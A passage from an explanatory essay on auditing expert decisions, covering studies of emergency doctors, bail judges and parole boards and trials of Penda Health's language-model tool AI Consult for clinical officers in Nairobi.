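Mullainathan and Obermeyer repeated part of the analysis on 4.4 million emergency visits by patients in Medicare, the American public insurance programme that mainly covers older people. They classed 52.6% of tests as over-testing, and estimated that the number of patients who should have had a test but didn't was at least 17.9% of the number tested. This suggests that the pattern isn't limited to one hospital. But insurance claims contain no ECG or troponin results and no shift times, so the researchers couldn't repeat the shift comparison or the checks for private information about frailty.

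Mullainathan and Obermeyer also tried to identify the doctors' mistakes. They used a type of regression that limits how many variables it keeps. The version that best predicted test results kept 224 variables, while the version that best predicted the doctors' choices kept only 49. The doctors left much of the available information unused, but they mostly gave sensible weights to what they did use. Chest pain was an exception. Patients who reported it were 16 percentage points more likely to be tested than others at the same predicted risk, though some of them may have looked sicker than their records suggested. Mullainathan and Obermeyer present this analysis as exploratory.

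Differences in skill could also explain over-testing. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research describes a study of more than 4 million possible pneumonia cases that challenges the view that doctors' decisions differ mainly because of their preferences. Mullainathan and Obermeyer explain that the radiologists in the study's model know their judgement is unreliable and compensate, for instance by ordering more tests to miss fewer cases. A doctor like this who tests many low-risk patients may be doing the best they can with limited skill. An audit would correctly identify the tests as wasteful, but telling the doctor to order fewer would lead to more missed cases unless the doctor also got better at judging risk.

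The model can also be wrong. *AI-guided refinement of coronary revascularization need* (2025) examined the errors of models that predict which patients with suspected heart attacks need a blocked artery reopened. The patients the models missed were often older women with persistent breathlessness and lower troponin levels, who lacked the ST elevation that marks the most obvious heart attacks. An audit tool built on such a model could pass a doctor who sent one of these women home and flag a doctor who correctly tested her.

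The findings about heart-attack testing all come from past records. The doctors never saw the predictions, so the study can't show whether flags would have improved their decisions. Currie, MacLeod and Musen (2026), in *Doctor Decision-Making and Patient Outcomes*, review economists' research on how doctors make decisions and conclude that the use of this research to improve care is "still limited".

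### Testing whether experts add information

Mullainathan and Obermeyer obtained some of the doctors' private information, the ECGs, so they could show that the doctors had it. An auditor usually can't obtain such information. *Auditing for Human Expertise*, by Alur, Laine and colleagues, offers a way to detect private information without knowing what it is.

The test checks whether the expert's decision a helps predict the outcome y among cases with the same record x. If the expert uses nothing relevant beyond x, then a and y will be independent given x, so the decision won't help.

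A doctor sees two patients with identical records, admits one and sends the other home. One of the two later has a serious bleed. If the doctor has no information beyond the records, the patient who bleeds is equally likely to be the one admitted or the one sent home. If the doctor admits the patient who bleeds much more often than chance across many such pairs, the doctor must know something that isn't in the records.

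Alur and colleagues turn this into a procedure:

1. Match the cases into pairs with records as similar as possible.
2. Calculate the expert's total loss, for example the number of wrong decisions.
3. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the expert's two decisions, then recalculate the loss.
4. Repeat the third step many times, and find how often the swapped decisions do as well as the real ones.

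If they rarely do, the expert's performance is unlikely to be luck. That result implies that no model using only x, however sophisticated, could capture everything the expert knows. The pairs have to be close matches, because an expert can tell two patients apart without private information if their records differ.

The procedure could distinguish the two versions of the hospital example if the auditor knew every patient's outcome. The auditor would pair each of the 40 tested patients who had vague symptoms with an untested patient who also had them. In the first version, about 3.6 pairs would have a blockage only in the tested patient and 3.6 only in the untested patient, so swapping the decisions would make no difference on average. In the second version, about 29 pairs would have a blockage only in the tested patient and 0.3 only in the untested patient.

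Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients seen at three hospitals' emergency departments for acute gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. Doctors had to decide whether to admit each patient. The researchers judged that admission was, or would have been, correct if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or was sent home and then readmitted within 30 days. They compared the doctors' decisions with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk based on nine facts such as blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin. The score runs from 0 to 23, and guidelines allow doctors to send home patients who score 0 or 1.

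| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Correct decisions | Patients needing admission who got it | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' choice | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

Using the score would have led to more correct decisions than the doctors made, but whether it would have been better depends on how bad it is to send home someone who needed care. Compared with the doctors, admitting everyone who scored above 1 would have avoided roughly 190 unnecessary admissions and sent home about 15 more patients who needed to stay. An auditor might conclude from these figures that the doctors' departures from the score were mostly mistakes.

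The pairing test shows that this would be too simple. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values for all nine facts, swapping the doctors' decisions would have caused more errors in 42 pairs and fewer in 2. If the doctors had been guessing, the chance of a split that lopsided in their favour would have been less than one in a billion. They were using information the score leaves out, and Alur and colleagues suggest blood thinners as an example, since these drugs can make bleeding worse.

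Experts can therefore have useful extra information and still be less accurate than a formula. In the earlier calculation, the doctor's inconsistency reduced accuracy more than what they learned at the bedside improved it. Replacing the expert with the formula would lose that extra information, and combining the two might be more accurate than using either alone.

The doctors' advantage appeared in only a small share of the 1,000 pairs, so the test gives strong evidence that they knew something extra, but not that it often changed the outcome. This information was private only in the sense that the nine facts in the score left it out. A model with access to the full medical record might have accounted for the blood thinners.

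A more serious problem is that admission can affect the outcome. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't allow for this. A patient in hospital may get a procedure that the same patient wouldn't have had at home, and in the test this would look like foresight by the doctor. The danger is smaller here because a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decides on the procedure, and because the researchers counted patients who had to come back. Counting them also reduces the problem of selective labels, which would otherwise prevent the test from working, since it needs an outcome for every patient.

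Even a clear result describes the doctors only as a group. It can give a hospital reason not to treat every departure from the score as an error, but it can't show which departures relied on the extra information. For a particular flagged patient, someone still has to ask the doctor what they saw.

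## When the expert may have other aims: bail and parole decisions

An audit's third premise, after those about private information and missing outcomes, is that the expert and the auditor want the same thing. Hardly anyone disputed the aim in the heart-attack study, but the premise is less secure for judges and parole boards. They may care about a defendant's children or the gravity of a crime, and the data seldom show how much weight they gave such things.

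### Omitted payoffs

An omitted payoff is a legitimate aim of the expert that the auditor's measure of success leaves out, such as the sparing doctor's wish to protect frail patients from an invasive procedure. Bail decisions can involve omitted payoffs too. After an arrest in the United States, a judge often has to decide whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. Suppose a judge considers a missed court date five times as bad as keeping someone in jail until trial. Jail is then worthwhile when the risk of a missed date is above one in five, or 20%. But in this example, jailing a lone parent of young children does twice as much harm, so the judge's threshold for lone parents is 40%.

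This judge releases a lone parent with a 30% risk and detains a man without children whose risk is 25%. Both decisions follow the judge's rule. An auditor whose data include the risks but not whether defendants have children sees that the judge released the riskier defendant and detained the safer one, and concludes that at least one decision was wrong. A better risk model wouldn't help, because the auditor and the judge already agree about the risks.

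However, the auditor should allow only for legitimate aims. A judge who is harsher towards Black defendants is also pursuing an aim that the auditor's measure leaves out, so an auditor who allowed for every aim would excuse prejudice as well as mercy.

### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Kleinberg and colleagues also modelled judges' decisions, and asked whether an algorithm could decide which defendants to release better than New York City's judges did. Their cases date from November 2008 to November 2013. Rambachan and Ludwig later used the same data in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (2024) and counted 1,460,462 arrests, of which 758,027 led to a decision about release. Most of Kleinberg and colleagues' main results concern failure to appear in court, because that was the risk judges were supposed to consider under New York law. Their algorithm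 used only information available to the judge at the hearing.

A detained defendant can't miss a court date, so the data don't show whether he would have missed one if released, a problem called selective labels. Kleinberg and colleagues got around part of this problem by comparing lenient judges with strict ones, who see similar defendants because courts assign cases more or less at random. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants, and 14 of the 90 miss court. Stricter judges release 80, and 12 of them miss court. The researchers can start with the lenient judges' 90 releases and have the algorithm detain the 10 it ranks as riskiest. They know the outcomes of all 90, so they don't have to guess what anyone the lenient judges detained would have done. If 5 of those 10 missed court, then 9 of the remaining 80 did, compared with 12 of the strict judges' 80.

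The study's best-known results come from a simulation in which the algorithm ranked all defendants by risk and chose whom to release. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that this could cut crime, which here mostly means missed court dates, by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or cut the jailing rate by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. These figures are less certain than the comparison of lenient and strict judges, because they depend on estimates of what detained defendants would have done if released.

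The researchers also considered whether the judges might have had other aims. A judge who worries mainly about violence might accept more missed court dates to prevent it, and a judge who worries about racial inequality might depart from the risk ranking to reduce it. If so, the algorithm's gains should come at the expense of those aims. But the simulated gains extended to every category of crime, including violent crime, and the algorithm could achieve them while reducing racial disparities. This is good evidence against those two explanations, but it can't rule out aims that the data don't measure, such as keeping single parents out of jail.

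Comparing an algorithm with all the judges together also requires strong assumptions. Rambachan points out that such a comparison supports conclusions about mistakes only if judges' values are the same for every defendant, all judges share those values, and their private information doesn't vary between judges. He set out to test judges one at a time under weaker assumptions.

### When no pattern of decisions can be shown to be mistaken

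Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, describes a judge who knows the recorded facts x, sees further facts z in the courtroom, and uses both to estimate the risk that a defendant will miss court. The judge releases defendants whose estimated risk is below a threshold, which depends on how bad the judge thinks detention is compared with a missed court date. A judge makes systematic prediction mistakes if no combination of reasonable values and private information would make the decisions sensible for someone with accurate beliefs about risk. The auditor has to specify in advance which values count as reasonable.

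Without such limits, the auditor can never find a mistake. Suppose a judge releases 90% of defendants with a history of missed court dates and 40% of those with clean records. If any recorded fact may affect what the judge values, the auditor cannot call even this absurd-looking pattern a mistake, because the judge may think it worse to jail people who have missed court before. The threshold can then differ for every kind of record, so some set of thresholds will fit any pattern of releases.

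Missing outcomes can also excuse a judge's apparent mistakes. Nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done if released, so perhaps every detained person with a clean record would have fled and the judge could tell. If the missing outcomes may take any value, private information can justify any pattern of decisions, even when the auditor knows that the judge cares only about risk. Rambachan (2022), the working paper that preceded the article, proves that mistakes are untestable if either the judge's aims or the missing outcomes are left unrestricted.

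An auditor therefore needs two restrictions. The first, which economists call an exclusion restriction, assumes that some recorded facts matter to the judge only as signs of risk. For example, a judge may be gentler with young defendants or stricter about serious charges, but care about past missed court dates only because they help to predict future ones. Under this assumption, the judge applies a single risk threshold to defendants of similar age who face similar charges. The second restriction limits what the missing outcomes could be, and the auditor can find that limit by comparing judges.

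### Finding a misranking

If a judge applies one risk threshold to a group of defendants, everyone the judge releases has an estimated risk at or below it, and everyone the judge detains has an estimated risk at or above it. If those estimates are accurate, no set of released defendants should miss court more often, on average, than any set of detained defendants would have if released. If one does, the judge has misranked the defendants, and no threshold on accurate risk estimates can explain the decisions.

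In the invented example below, all defendants are alike in age and charge. The audited judge has seen 100 with clean records and 100 who have previously missed a court date. A more lenient judge has also seen 100 with clean records.

| | Audited judge, clean record | Lenient judge, clean record | Audited judge, past missed dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 70 | 95 | 60 |
| Missed court after release | 7 | 10 | 24 |
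| Detained | 30 | 5 | 40 |

The first step is to work out the largest number of the audited judge's 30 detained defendants with clean records who could have missed court if released. The lenient judge released 95 of 100 defendants with clean records, and 10 of them missed court. The 5 detained might all have missed court too, so at most 15 of the 100 would have done so. Cases reach the judges more or less at random, so the same limit should apply to the audited judge's 100 defendants with clean records, apart from chance differences. Seven of the defendants the audited judge released missed court, which leaves at most 8 of the 30 detained, or 27%.

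The second step is to compare this figure with the rate of missed court dates among the 60 people the judge released despite their past missed dates. Of these, 24 missed court, or 40%. The judge's threshold would have to be at least 40% to justify these releases, but at most 27% to justify the detentions.

Private information can't resolve the contradiction. The 40% is the rate of missed court dates among people the judge released using everything learned in the courtroom, and the 27% is an upper limit on the rate among those the judge detained with the same knowledge. The judge could have released all 30 of the detained defendants with clean records and detained 30 of the 60 others at random. The number of releases would have stayed at 130, and missed court dates would have fallen from 31 to at most 27 on average.

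The test requires a sufficiently lenient colleague for comparison. If the lenient judge had released only 80 of 100 defendants with clean records, and 8 of those 80 had missed court, then as many as 28 of the 100 might have missed court if all had been released. The upper limit for the audited judge's detained defendants would rise to 21 out of 30, or 70%, and the auditor could no longer show a misranking, even though the audited judge had made the same decisions.

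### Testing New York's judges

Rambachan and Ludwig applied the test to the New York data. They restricted the analysis to Black and white defendants, and dropped judges with fewer than 100 cases and courtroom shifts where they couldn't compare judges. This left 569,265 cases and 265 judges. They then tested the 25 busiest judges, who had each decided at least 5,000 of these cases and 243,118 in total. Before relying on random assignment, they checked that lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants within the same courtroom, shift, day of the week and month.

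Even this many cases leave too few for each combination of recorded facts. Reducing each fact to a yes or no would still have left 134,062 combinations, with an average of 4.24 cases in each. As in the heart-attack study, the researchers used a model only to group cases. They trained it on defendants released by other judges, then used its predictions to sort each audited judge's defendants into ten bands of risk.

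The researchers repeated the test under four assumptions about which recorded facts might directly affect a judge's values: none, race alone, race and age, or race and whether the charge was a felony. Allowing for race separates prejudice from misjudged risk, so a judge who knowingly applies a stricter threshold to Black defendants could pass a version that allows for race and still be discriminating.

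At least 20% of the 25 judges tested, or at least five, made systematic prediction mistakes. Rambachan gives the same figure in the published article. It is a minimum because other judges may have made mistakes that the test couldn't detect, and it doesn't cover the 240 less busy judges.

These judges mostly erred by underreacting to differences in risk, treating low-risk and high-risk defendants too much alike. According to Rambachan's working paper, the evidence comes from defendants at the extremes of predicted risk, so the judges weren't failing at fine distinctions between similar people.

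However, a misranking may mean either that the judge misjudged risk or that the auditor was wrong about what the judge values. Rambachan and Ludwig give the example of family circumstances, which the data don't include. If judges learn of them in court and care about them, the auditor could mistake that concern for error. This happens only if a circumstance raises both the risk of missing court and the harm of detention, or lowers both. Being a lone parent can raise both, because childcare can make it hard to get to court and jail would separate the parent from the children. If many of the 60 risky defendants released in the example were lone parents, the judge might have made no mistake.

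Varying the assumptions about race, age and charge doesn't address this possibility. But such circumstances could explain the New York results only if they were common among the defendants most likely to miss court and mattered a lot to the judges who failed the test. The researchers acknowledge that their conclusion depends on the assumption about values. They also note that New York changed its bail law substantially in 2019, so the results may not describe its judges today.

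### Replacing some decisions or all of them

In the working paper, Rambachan estimated what would happen if an algorithmic rule replaced the judges who, according to the test, misjudged risk. He scored each arrangement by a weighted average of the rate of missed court dates among released defendants and the share of defendants detained, so lower scores were better. Because nobody knows whether detained defendants would have missed court dates if released, he compared the worst score each arrangement could have received, given the data.

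When the rule took over only the decisions at the extremes of risk where the judges made mistakes, it never did worse than the judges across the weights he considered, and it did up to 20% better. When it took over all of these judges' decisions, it did up to 25% worse than the judges for some weights. The published abstract keeps the first finding, that replacing judges where they make systematic mistakes "dominates the status quo".

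One likely reason for the difference is that a judge who misjudges the extremes may still learn something useful about defendants in the middle, and full automation discards that information. The worst-case scoring also penalises a rule for releasing people whose behaviour nobody has observed. Proof that a judge makes mistakes in some cases is therefore a poor argument for automating all of that judge's decisions. Rambachan and Ludwig present the replacement as a thought exercise and expect judges to keep the final say.

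### Parole in New York State

Parole boards decide whether to release people who have served the minimum term of a sentence such as 15 years to life. In 2011, New York's legislature told the state's parole board to focus on prisoners' rehabilitation and their risk of reoffending. Critics said the board kept refusing people parole because of their original crimes. The Vera Institute of Justice, a research and advocacy organisation, later read the transcripts of 168 hearings that ended in refusal and reported that most of the prisoners had low risk scores.

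*An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions* (Laqueur and Copus, 2022) tried to measure how far the parole board's decisions were from ones based on risk. Between 2012 and 2015, 19,713 people had parole hearings. The researchers trained a model on 4,168 Black, Hispanic and white men who left prison on parole. It used 91 facts, including age, sentence and arrest history, to predict whether a man would be arrested within three years, and whether he would be arrested for a violent felony. The researchers then ranked prisoners by predicted risk and simulated a board that released those with the lowest risk first, until its arrest rate matched the real board's. From this, they estimated that the board could have more than doubled its release rate.

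The estimate depends on the model being accurate for people the board refused to release. The New York bail researchers could compare lenient and strict judges, but the parole data didn't identify the commissioners. Even with that information, the comparison might not have helped much. If the most lenient commissioner released 40% of prisoners, for instance, the comparison would provide no outcomes for the other 60%. Laqueur and Copus used three other checks.

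The first check looked at refused prisoners who had another hearing two years later. They won release at least as often as a model of the board's decisions predicted. If commissioners had seen something worrying that was missing from the data, these prisoners should have won release less often than predicted. This check relies on an imitation model, and it tests whether the board had a hidden reason for refusing people, not whether the reason was good.

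The second check covered 6,784 men whom the board had denied parole and who left prison when their sentences expired. The model predicted their overall arrests accurately but slightly underestimated their arrests for violence. These men were older by then, and older people generally commit fewer crimes, so the check may make an earlier release look safer than it would have been.

The third check doesn't have that problem. The board's release rate rose from an average of 20% in 2012–2015 to 31% in 2017, so the men it released in 2017 probably included some it would have refused earlier. Among 1,998 men released that year, the model accurately predicted violent arrests over one year but slightly underestimated non-violent ones.

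As a further check, Laqueur and Copus assumed that refused prisoners were up to twice as likely to be arrested as the model predicted. They estimated that even then, the board could have more than doubled its release rate without raising either arrest rate, or released the same number of people and roughly halved both rates. It could have made either change while also eliminating racial disparities in release. Small errors in the predictions are therefore unlikely to explain the result.

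Omitted payoffs are harder to dismiss because this comparison scores the board on risk alone, whereas Rambachan's test allows judges some freedom in what they value. Laqueur and Copus accept that the board may also consider retribution and rehabilitation, but reply that many people think risk should be central to parole, and that even those who value retribution usually want risk to count for something. They add that, to the extent the law lets the board consider other things, they are evaluating the law as well as the board.

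The last reply seems best. Someone who believes that a murderer should serve more than the minimum sentence need not accept that the board made thousands of mistakes. But that person can use the study to estimate how many low-risk people are kept in prison by acting on that belief. It doesn't follow that an algorithm should decide who gets parole, and Laqueur and Copus say they are not proposing that.

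### Judges who override a risk score

The dispute over aims is easier to settle where the law specifies them. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), a working paper that had not been peer reviewed, studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States. The law there allows judges to consider facts about a defendant only if they bear on the risk of misconduct before trial, meaning failure to appear or arrest for a new crime. Judges are explicitly told not to detain people for other reasons, such as a refusal to admit guilt.

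These judges see an algorithm's risk score and recommendation before deciding. Whenever a judge overrides the recommendation, the record contains a disagreement that researchers can audit.

A judge might override the recommendation because they see the defendant's risk differently, or because they prefer to release more people. Angelova and colleagues separated the two by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge releases 80% of defendants, they ask how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who differs from the algorithm only in leniency will match its misconduct rate. A judge who recognises risk better than the algorithm will have a lower rate, and one who recognises it less well will have a higher rate.

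The researchers again lacked outcomes for people the algorithm would have released but a judge detained. Because cases were assigned to judges almost at random, they could compare judges with different release rates and extrapolate from the pattern to estimate the missing outcomes. This involves more guesswork than Rambachan's limits, but several methods of extrapolation gave similar results, including one that extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge and put limits on the rest.

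On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, a 15% increase on the average rate. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. These judges were as lenient as the others and had similar experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

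Both groups used the recorded facts in much the same way, so the difference seems to come from how they used information the algorithm didn't have. To test this, the researchers built a second algorithm that predicted the judges' release decisions from the recorded facts. The better judges outperformed this copy of their decisions, while the others did worse than theirs. As with judgmental bootstrapping, the result depends on whether a judge's private information helps more than the judge's inconsistency hurts.

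Some of the weaker judges' habits are also hard to explain by a legitimate aim. After hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, these judges became more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants, with no detectable change in misconduct rates. One defendant's arrest is not a reason to care less about another's freedom, so this looks like overreaction to a vivid event.

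The researchers also asked the judges what mattered to them when they required a defendant to pay money for release. The weaker judges put far more weight on demographic factors such as race, while the better ones put more weight on mental health, drug problems and whether the defendant could afford to pay. The evidence about the judges' reasoning is only suggestive, but it points to a problem for audits. If an audit tool flagged every override, the flags would be justified for most judges, but the tool would also flag the best judges for using information it lacked.

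### Are arrests and missed court dates the right measures?

All these studies evaluate decisions by arrests, missed court dates or both. A judge might object that neither is a good measure of justice. Police don't arrest everyone who commits a crime, and they may watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others. A person who forgets a court date counts the same as one who flees the country. Neither measure includes what detention does to the person in jail.

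The objection about policing is strongest for offences where officers have a lot of discretion, such as drug possession. Laqueur and Copus reply with separate results for violent felonies. They cite research that compares arrests with surveys of crime victims and suggests that racial gaps in arrests for violent crime reflect who commits the crimes more than whom the police catch. They also included race in their main model. If biased policing has given Black men longer arrest records, those records are weaker evidence of danger, and a model that ignores race will overestimate the risk these men pose. They also built a version without race, because the board can't legally consider it.

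The choice among recorded outcomes also seems to matter less than the objection suggests. Angelova and colleagues found similar results whether they counted only missed court dates, only new crimes, only new violent crimes, or a combination weighted by the social cost of each. These results would therefore give little support to a judge who defended a pattern of overrides by saying that violence matters more than missed court dates.

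Judges may also depart from a risk ranking to reduce racial inequality. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) used the assignment of cases to judges in New York to estimate the average risk of misconduct among white and Black defendants. They attribute two-thirds of the gap between the two groups' release rates to the disparate impact of the judges' decisions, because differences in risk couldn't account for it. This is evidence against that motive in New York, since judges trying to reduce racial inequality should have made the gap smaller than differences in risk alone would produce.

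The harm of detention is the hardest part of the objection to answer. Comparing a judge with an algorithm at the same release rate treats every detention as equally bad. A judge who spares the people jail would hurt most will have more missed court dates for the same number of detentions, and many people would think that worthwhile. Angelova and colleagues found similar results across groups defined by race, age, education and severity of charge. This counts against the idea that judges were favouring one of those groups, but it can't show whether they were sparing people who would lose a job or leave children without care.

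An auditor could collect that information, or ask judges to record it when they depart from a risk score. The law would still have to allow the reasons they give. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, a judge who detains a low-risk defendant solely because the charge is serious is breaking the rules, and the defendant hasn't been convicted of anything. A New York parole commissioner who denies parole to a low-risk prisoner because the crime was serious may be acting within the law, even though the legislature wanted risk and rehabilitation to come first.

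## Checking a clinician's plan before it is carried out

The heart-attack, bail and parole studies examined decisions that doctors and officials had already carried out. An audit tool can also check a decision while it is still a draft, so that the expert can correct a mistake before it does harm, or overrule the tool's flag because of something that isn't in the record. Medical researchers have built such tools since the early 1980s.

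### Critiquing systems

In many early medical decision systems, a doctor entered facts about a patient, answered the program's questions and received advice about diagnosis or treatment. With Perry Miller's program ATTENDING, an anaesthetist instead described a patient and the anaesthetic they intended to give, and the program commented on that plan. When Miller described the system in *Medical Plan-Analysis* (1983), it was being used experimentally to teach doctors specialising in anaesthesia.

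Miller objected that programs that simulate a doctor's decision-making in effect tell doctors how to practise medicine. He expected a critique of the doctor's own plan to have social, medical and legal advantages over such programs. *ATTENDING*, another paper on the system, suggests that clinicians might also accept a critique more readily. The system's comments concentrated on risks and the trade-offs between them. For instance, an anaesthetic that is safer for a patient's lungs may be riskier for the heart. Two plans can therefore both be reasonable, and a critiquing program can discuss the one the doctor chose without insisting on the other.

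ATTENDING required someone to enter the plan. Johan van der Lei's HyperCritic instead critiqued general practitioners' treatment of high blood pressure using only the electronic records they already kept. But van der Lei (1991) pointed out in *Critiquing Based on Computer-Stored Medical Records* that a doctor who critiques a colleague's treatment has to work out what the colleague was trying to achieve, and a program can do that only if the record contains enough clues. Doctors don't write their records for this purpose, so he set out to test whether the records held enough information for a useful critique.

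Later critiquing systems often used rules of the form "if these conditions hold, criticise". *How to translate therapeutic recommendations in clinical practice guidelines into rules* (2010) explains how to derive such rules for prescriptions from published guidelines. It also cites evidence that systems that comment unprompted change doctors' practice more than systems that doctors have to consult.

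### AI Consult

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda Health, a network of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, developed AI Consult, a tool that uses a language model to comment on patient visits. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a year of supervised practice. In the first version, introduced in February 2024, officers had to click a button to get comments. They used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

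The first version also gave some bad advice. Penda's own quality team checked 100 cases and found nothing unsafe, but *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026) reports a larger review, in which a panel of physicians examined 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%). Of those recommendations, 67 appeared in the officers' final notes. In 118 visits, which may overlap with those 115, the officer's first notes contained a risk that the final notes had fully removed. The tool seems to have done more good than harm, but not by a wide margin.

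The second version, from January 2025, runs automatically. Whenever an officer fills in one of five fields (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines) and moves on, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o, a general-purpose model made by OpenAI. The model replies in less than three seconds on average, giving a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider. Green means no concerns and appears as a tick. Yellow means moderate concerns and appears as a bell, which the officer can open or ignore. Red means a serious safety concern and opens a window that the officer must acknowledge before continuing. The officer can then change the plan or leave it as it is.

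Penda first tried having the model check the plan when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient, and taking it back was awkward. A check on a draft plan therefore has to come after the clinician has decided but before they have told anyone else.

The prompt adds a written rule to whatever standard the model learned in training. It contains a summary of clinical guidelines, information about Penda's clinics, and examples of records that deserve each colour. Penda also adjusted the standard to what its officers could manage. Missing vital signs trigger a red alert because a diagnosis without them is unsafe. Incomplete histories triggered so many red alerts in early tests that Penda relaxed the threshold, although it considered the alerts reasonable.

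Some officers still found that the tool applied the wrong standard. They asked for it to follow Kenyan guidelines more closely and to suggest locally available drugs. One complained about getting a red alert for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down.

AI Consult advises officers as well as auditing their decisions. An alert about a patient's history arrives before the officer has made a diagnosis, so by the end of the visit the officer has reached the plan with the tool's help.

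### Fewer errors in the notes

Korom and colleagues compared officers with and without AI Consult at 15 clinics between 30 January and 18 April 2025. Penda had in effect assigned the tool at random to half the officers at each clinic, though Korom and colleagues call the work a quality improvement study. The abstract lists 39,849 visits, but the two groups in the paper add up to 39,579.

A panel of 108 physicians from several countries, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. The physicians didn't know that the study was about a tool, or which officers had it. They scored each visit from 1 to 5 on its history, tests, diagnosis and treatment, and the researchers counted a score of 1 or 2 as an error.

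In the main period, from March, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7 to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7 to 18%). That is one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. These figures imply that about 35% of visits without the tool contained a diagnostic error, compared with 29% with it, and that about 57% contained a treatment error, compared with 49%. These rates are high, so the physicians rating the visits were strict. They also often disagreed. Agreement between two raters on whether a visit contained a diagnostic or treatment error was only about 0.2, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

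Because the tool ran silently for officers in the comparison group, the researchers knew which colour every visit would have ended with and could also check these flags against the physicians' ratings.

| Final colour | Visits with an error in diagnosis | Visits with an error in treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% |
| Green | 21% | 34% |

The decisions the tool flagged were worse, on average, than those it passed, as they should be if an audit tool works. But the physicians still found errors in a fifth of the diagnoses and a third of the treatments marked green. For the choice of tests, the colours had no detectable relation to the physicians' ratings. The physicians and the model worked from the same notes, so neither could have caught an error that was not evident from them.

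Giving officers the tool wasn't enough. In February, before Penda began to promote its use, treatment errors were only 4% lower with the tool, a difference that could easily be chance. Penda then appointed colleagues to coach the officers, and told each officer how their share of visits that ended with a red alert compared with other people's. By the end of the study, that share was about 20% among officers with the tool and 40% among those without it. The share of visits that began with a red alert also fell among officers with the tool, from 45% to 35%. They may have learned to avoid common mistakes, or just what to write to avoid an alert.

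OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and reporting, and selected the physicians who rated the notes. Seven of the 18 authors worked at the company, and the tool ran on its model. The raters were unaware of the comparison, which limits how much OpenAI's involvement could have influenced their scores, but the result still needed an independent test.

The study provided little evidence about patients' health. In follow-up calls, which only about 39% of patients answered, 3.8% of patients in the tool group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Patients' later behaviour was also a poor guide to the quality of care. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who had received only appropriate ones (7.9% compared with 12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicines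 they wanted.

### A trial that measured patients' health

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomised trial at all 16 clinics (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). They assigned 52 clinical officers to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it. Each officer stayed in one group throughout, because an officer who alternated could have carried over what they learned from the tool. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

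The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical guidance for developing the tool, but had no role in the trial's design, analysis or reporting. Two of the authors hold stock options in Penda.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants made follow-up calls on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group each patient was in. Two members of a panel of six Kenyan family physicians then reviewed each reported event, also without knowing the patient's group.

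The panel also rated the notes from 2,000 visits and preferred those written with the tool. The odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.36) and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan (1.25 to 2.34). Yet treatment failed in 2.2% of patients in the tool group (102 of 4,693) and 2.0% in the other group (94 of 4,654).

Decisions about particular conditions showed no clear improvement either. Among patients with a fever, 42% in the tool group and 46% in the other group got the right antibiotic treatment, which for some patients meant no antibiotics. Officers newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of adults with the tool and 5.5% without it. Both differences could be due to chance, and the fever group was small. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 US cents lower per patient with the tool, while the model cost about 4 cents per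 patient to run.

Other language-model trials published in 2026 tested different tools. For example, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a primary care chatbot in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, and Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) studied help with diagnosing kidney disease in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* (Jain, Wu and Wang, 2026), a systematic review of studies up to 2025, still describes the effects of such tools on clinical decisions and patients as uncertain.

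### Why the adjusted result points the other way

Treatment failed slightly more often in the tool group, but Agweyu and colleagues report an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77, which favours the tool. The odds of failure are the number of patients whose treatment failed divided by the number whose treatment didn't. The odds ratio is the odds in the tool group divided by the odds in the other group, so a value below 1 means lower odds of failure with the tool. The raw figures give a ratio of 1.08. The adjusted figure comes from a model that accounts for differences between clinics and between officers.

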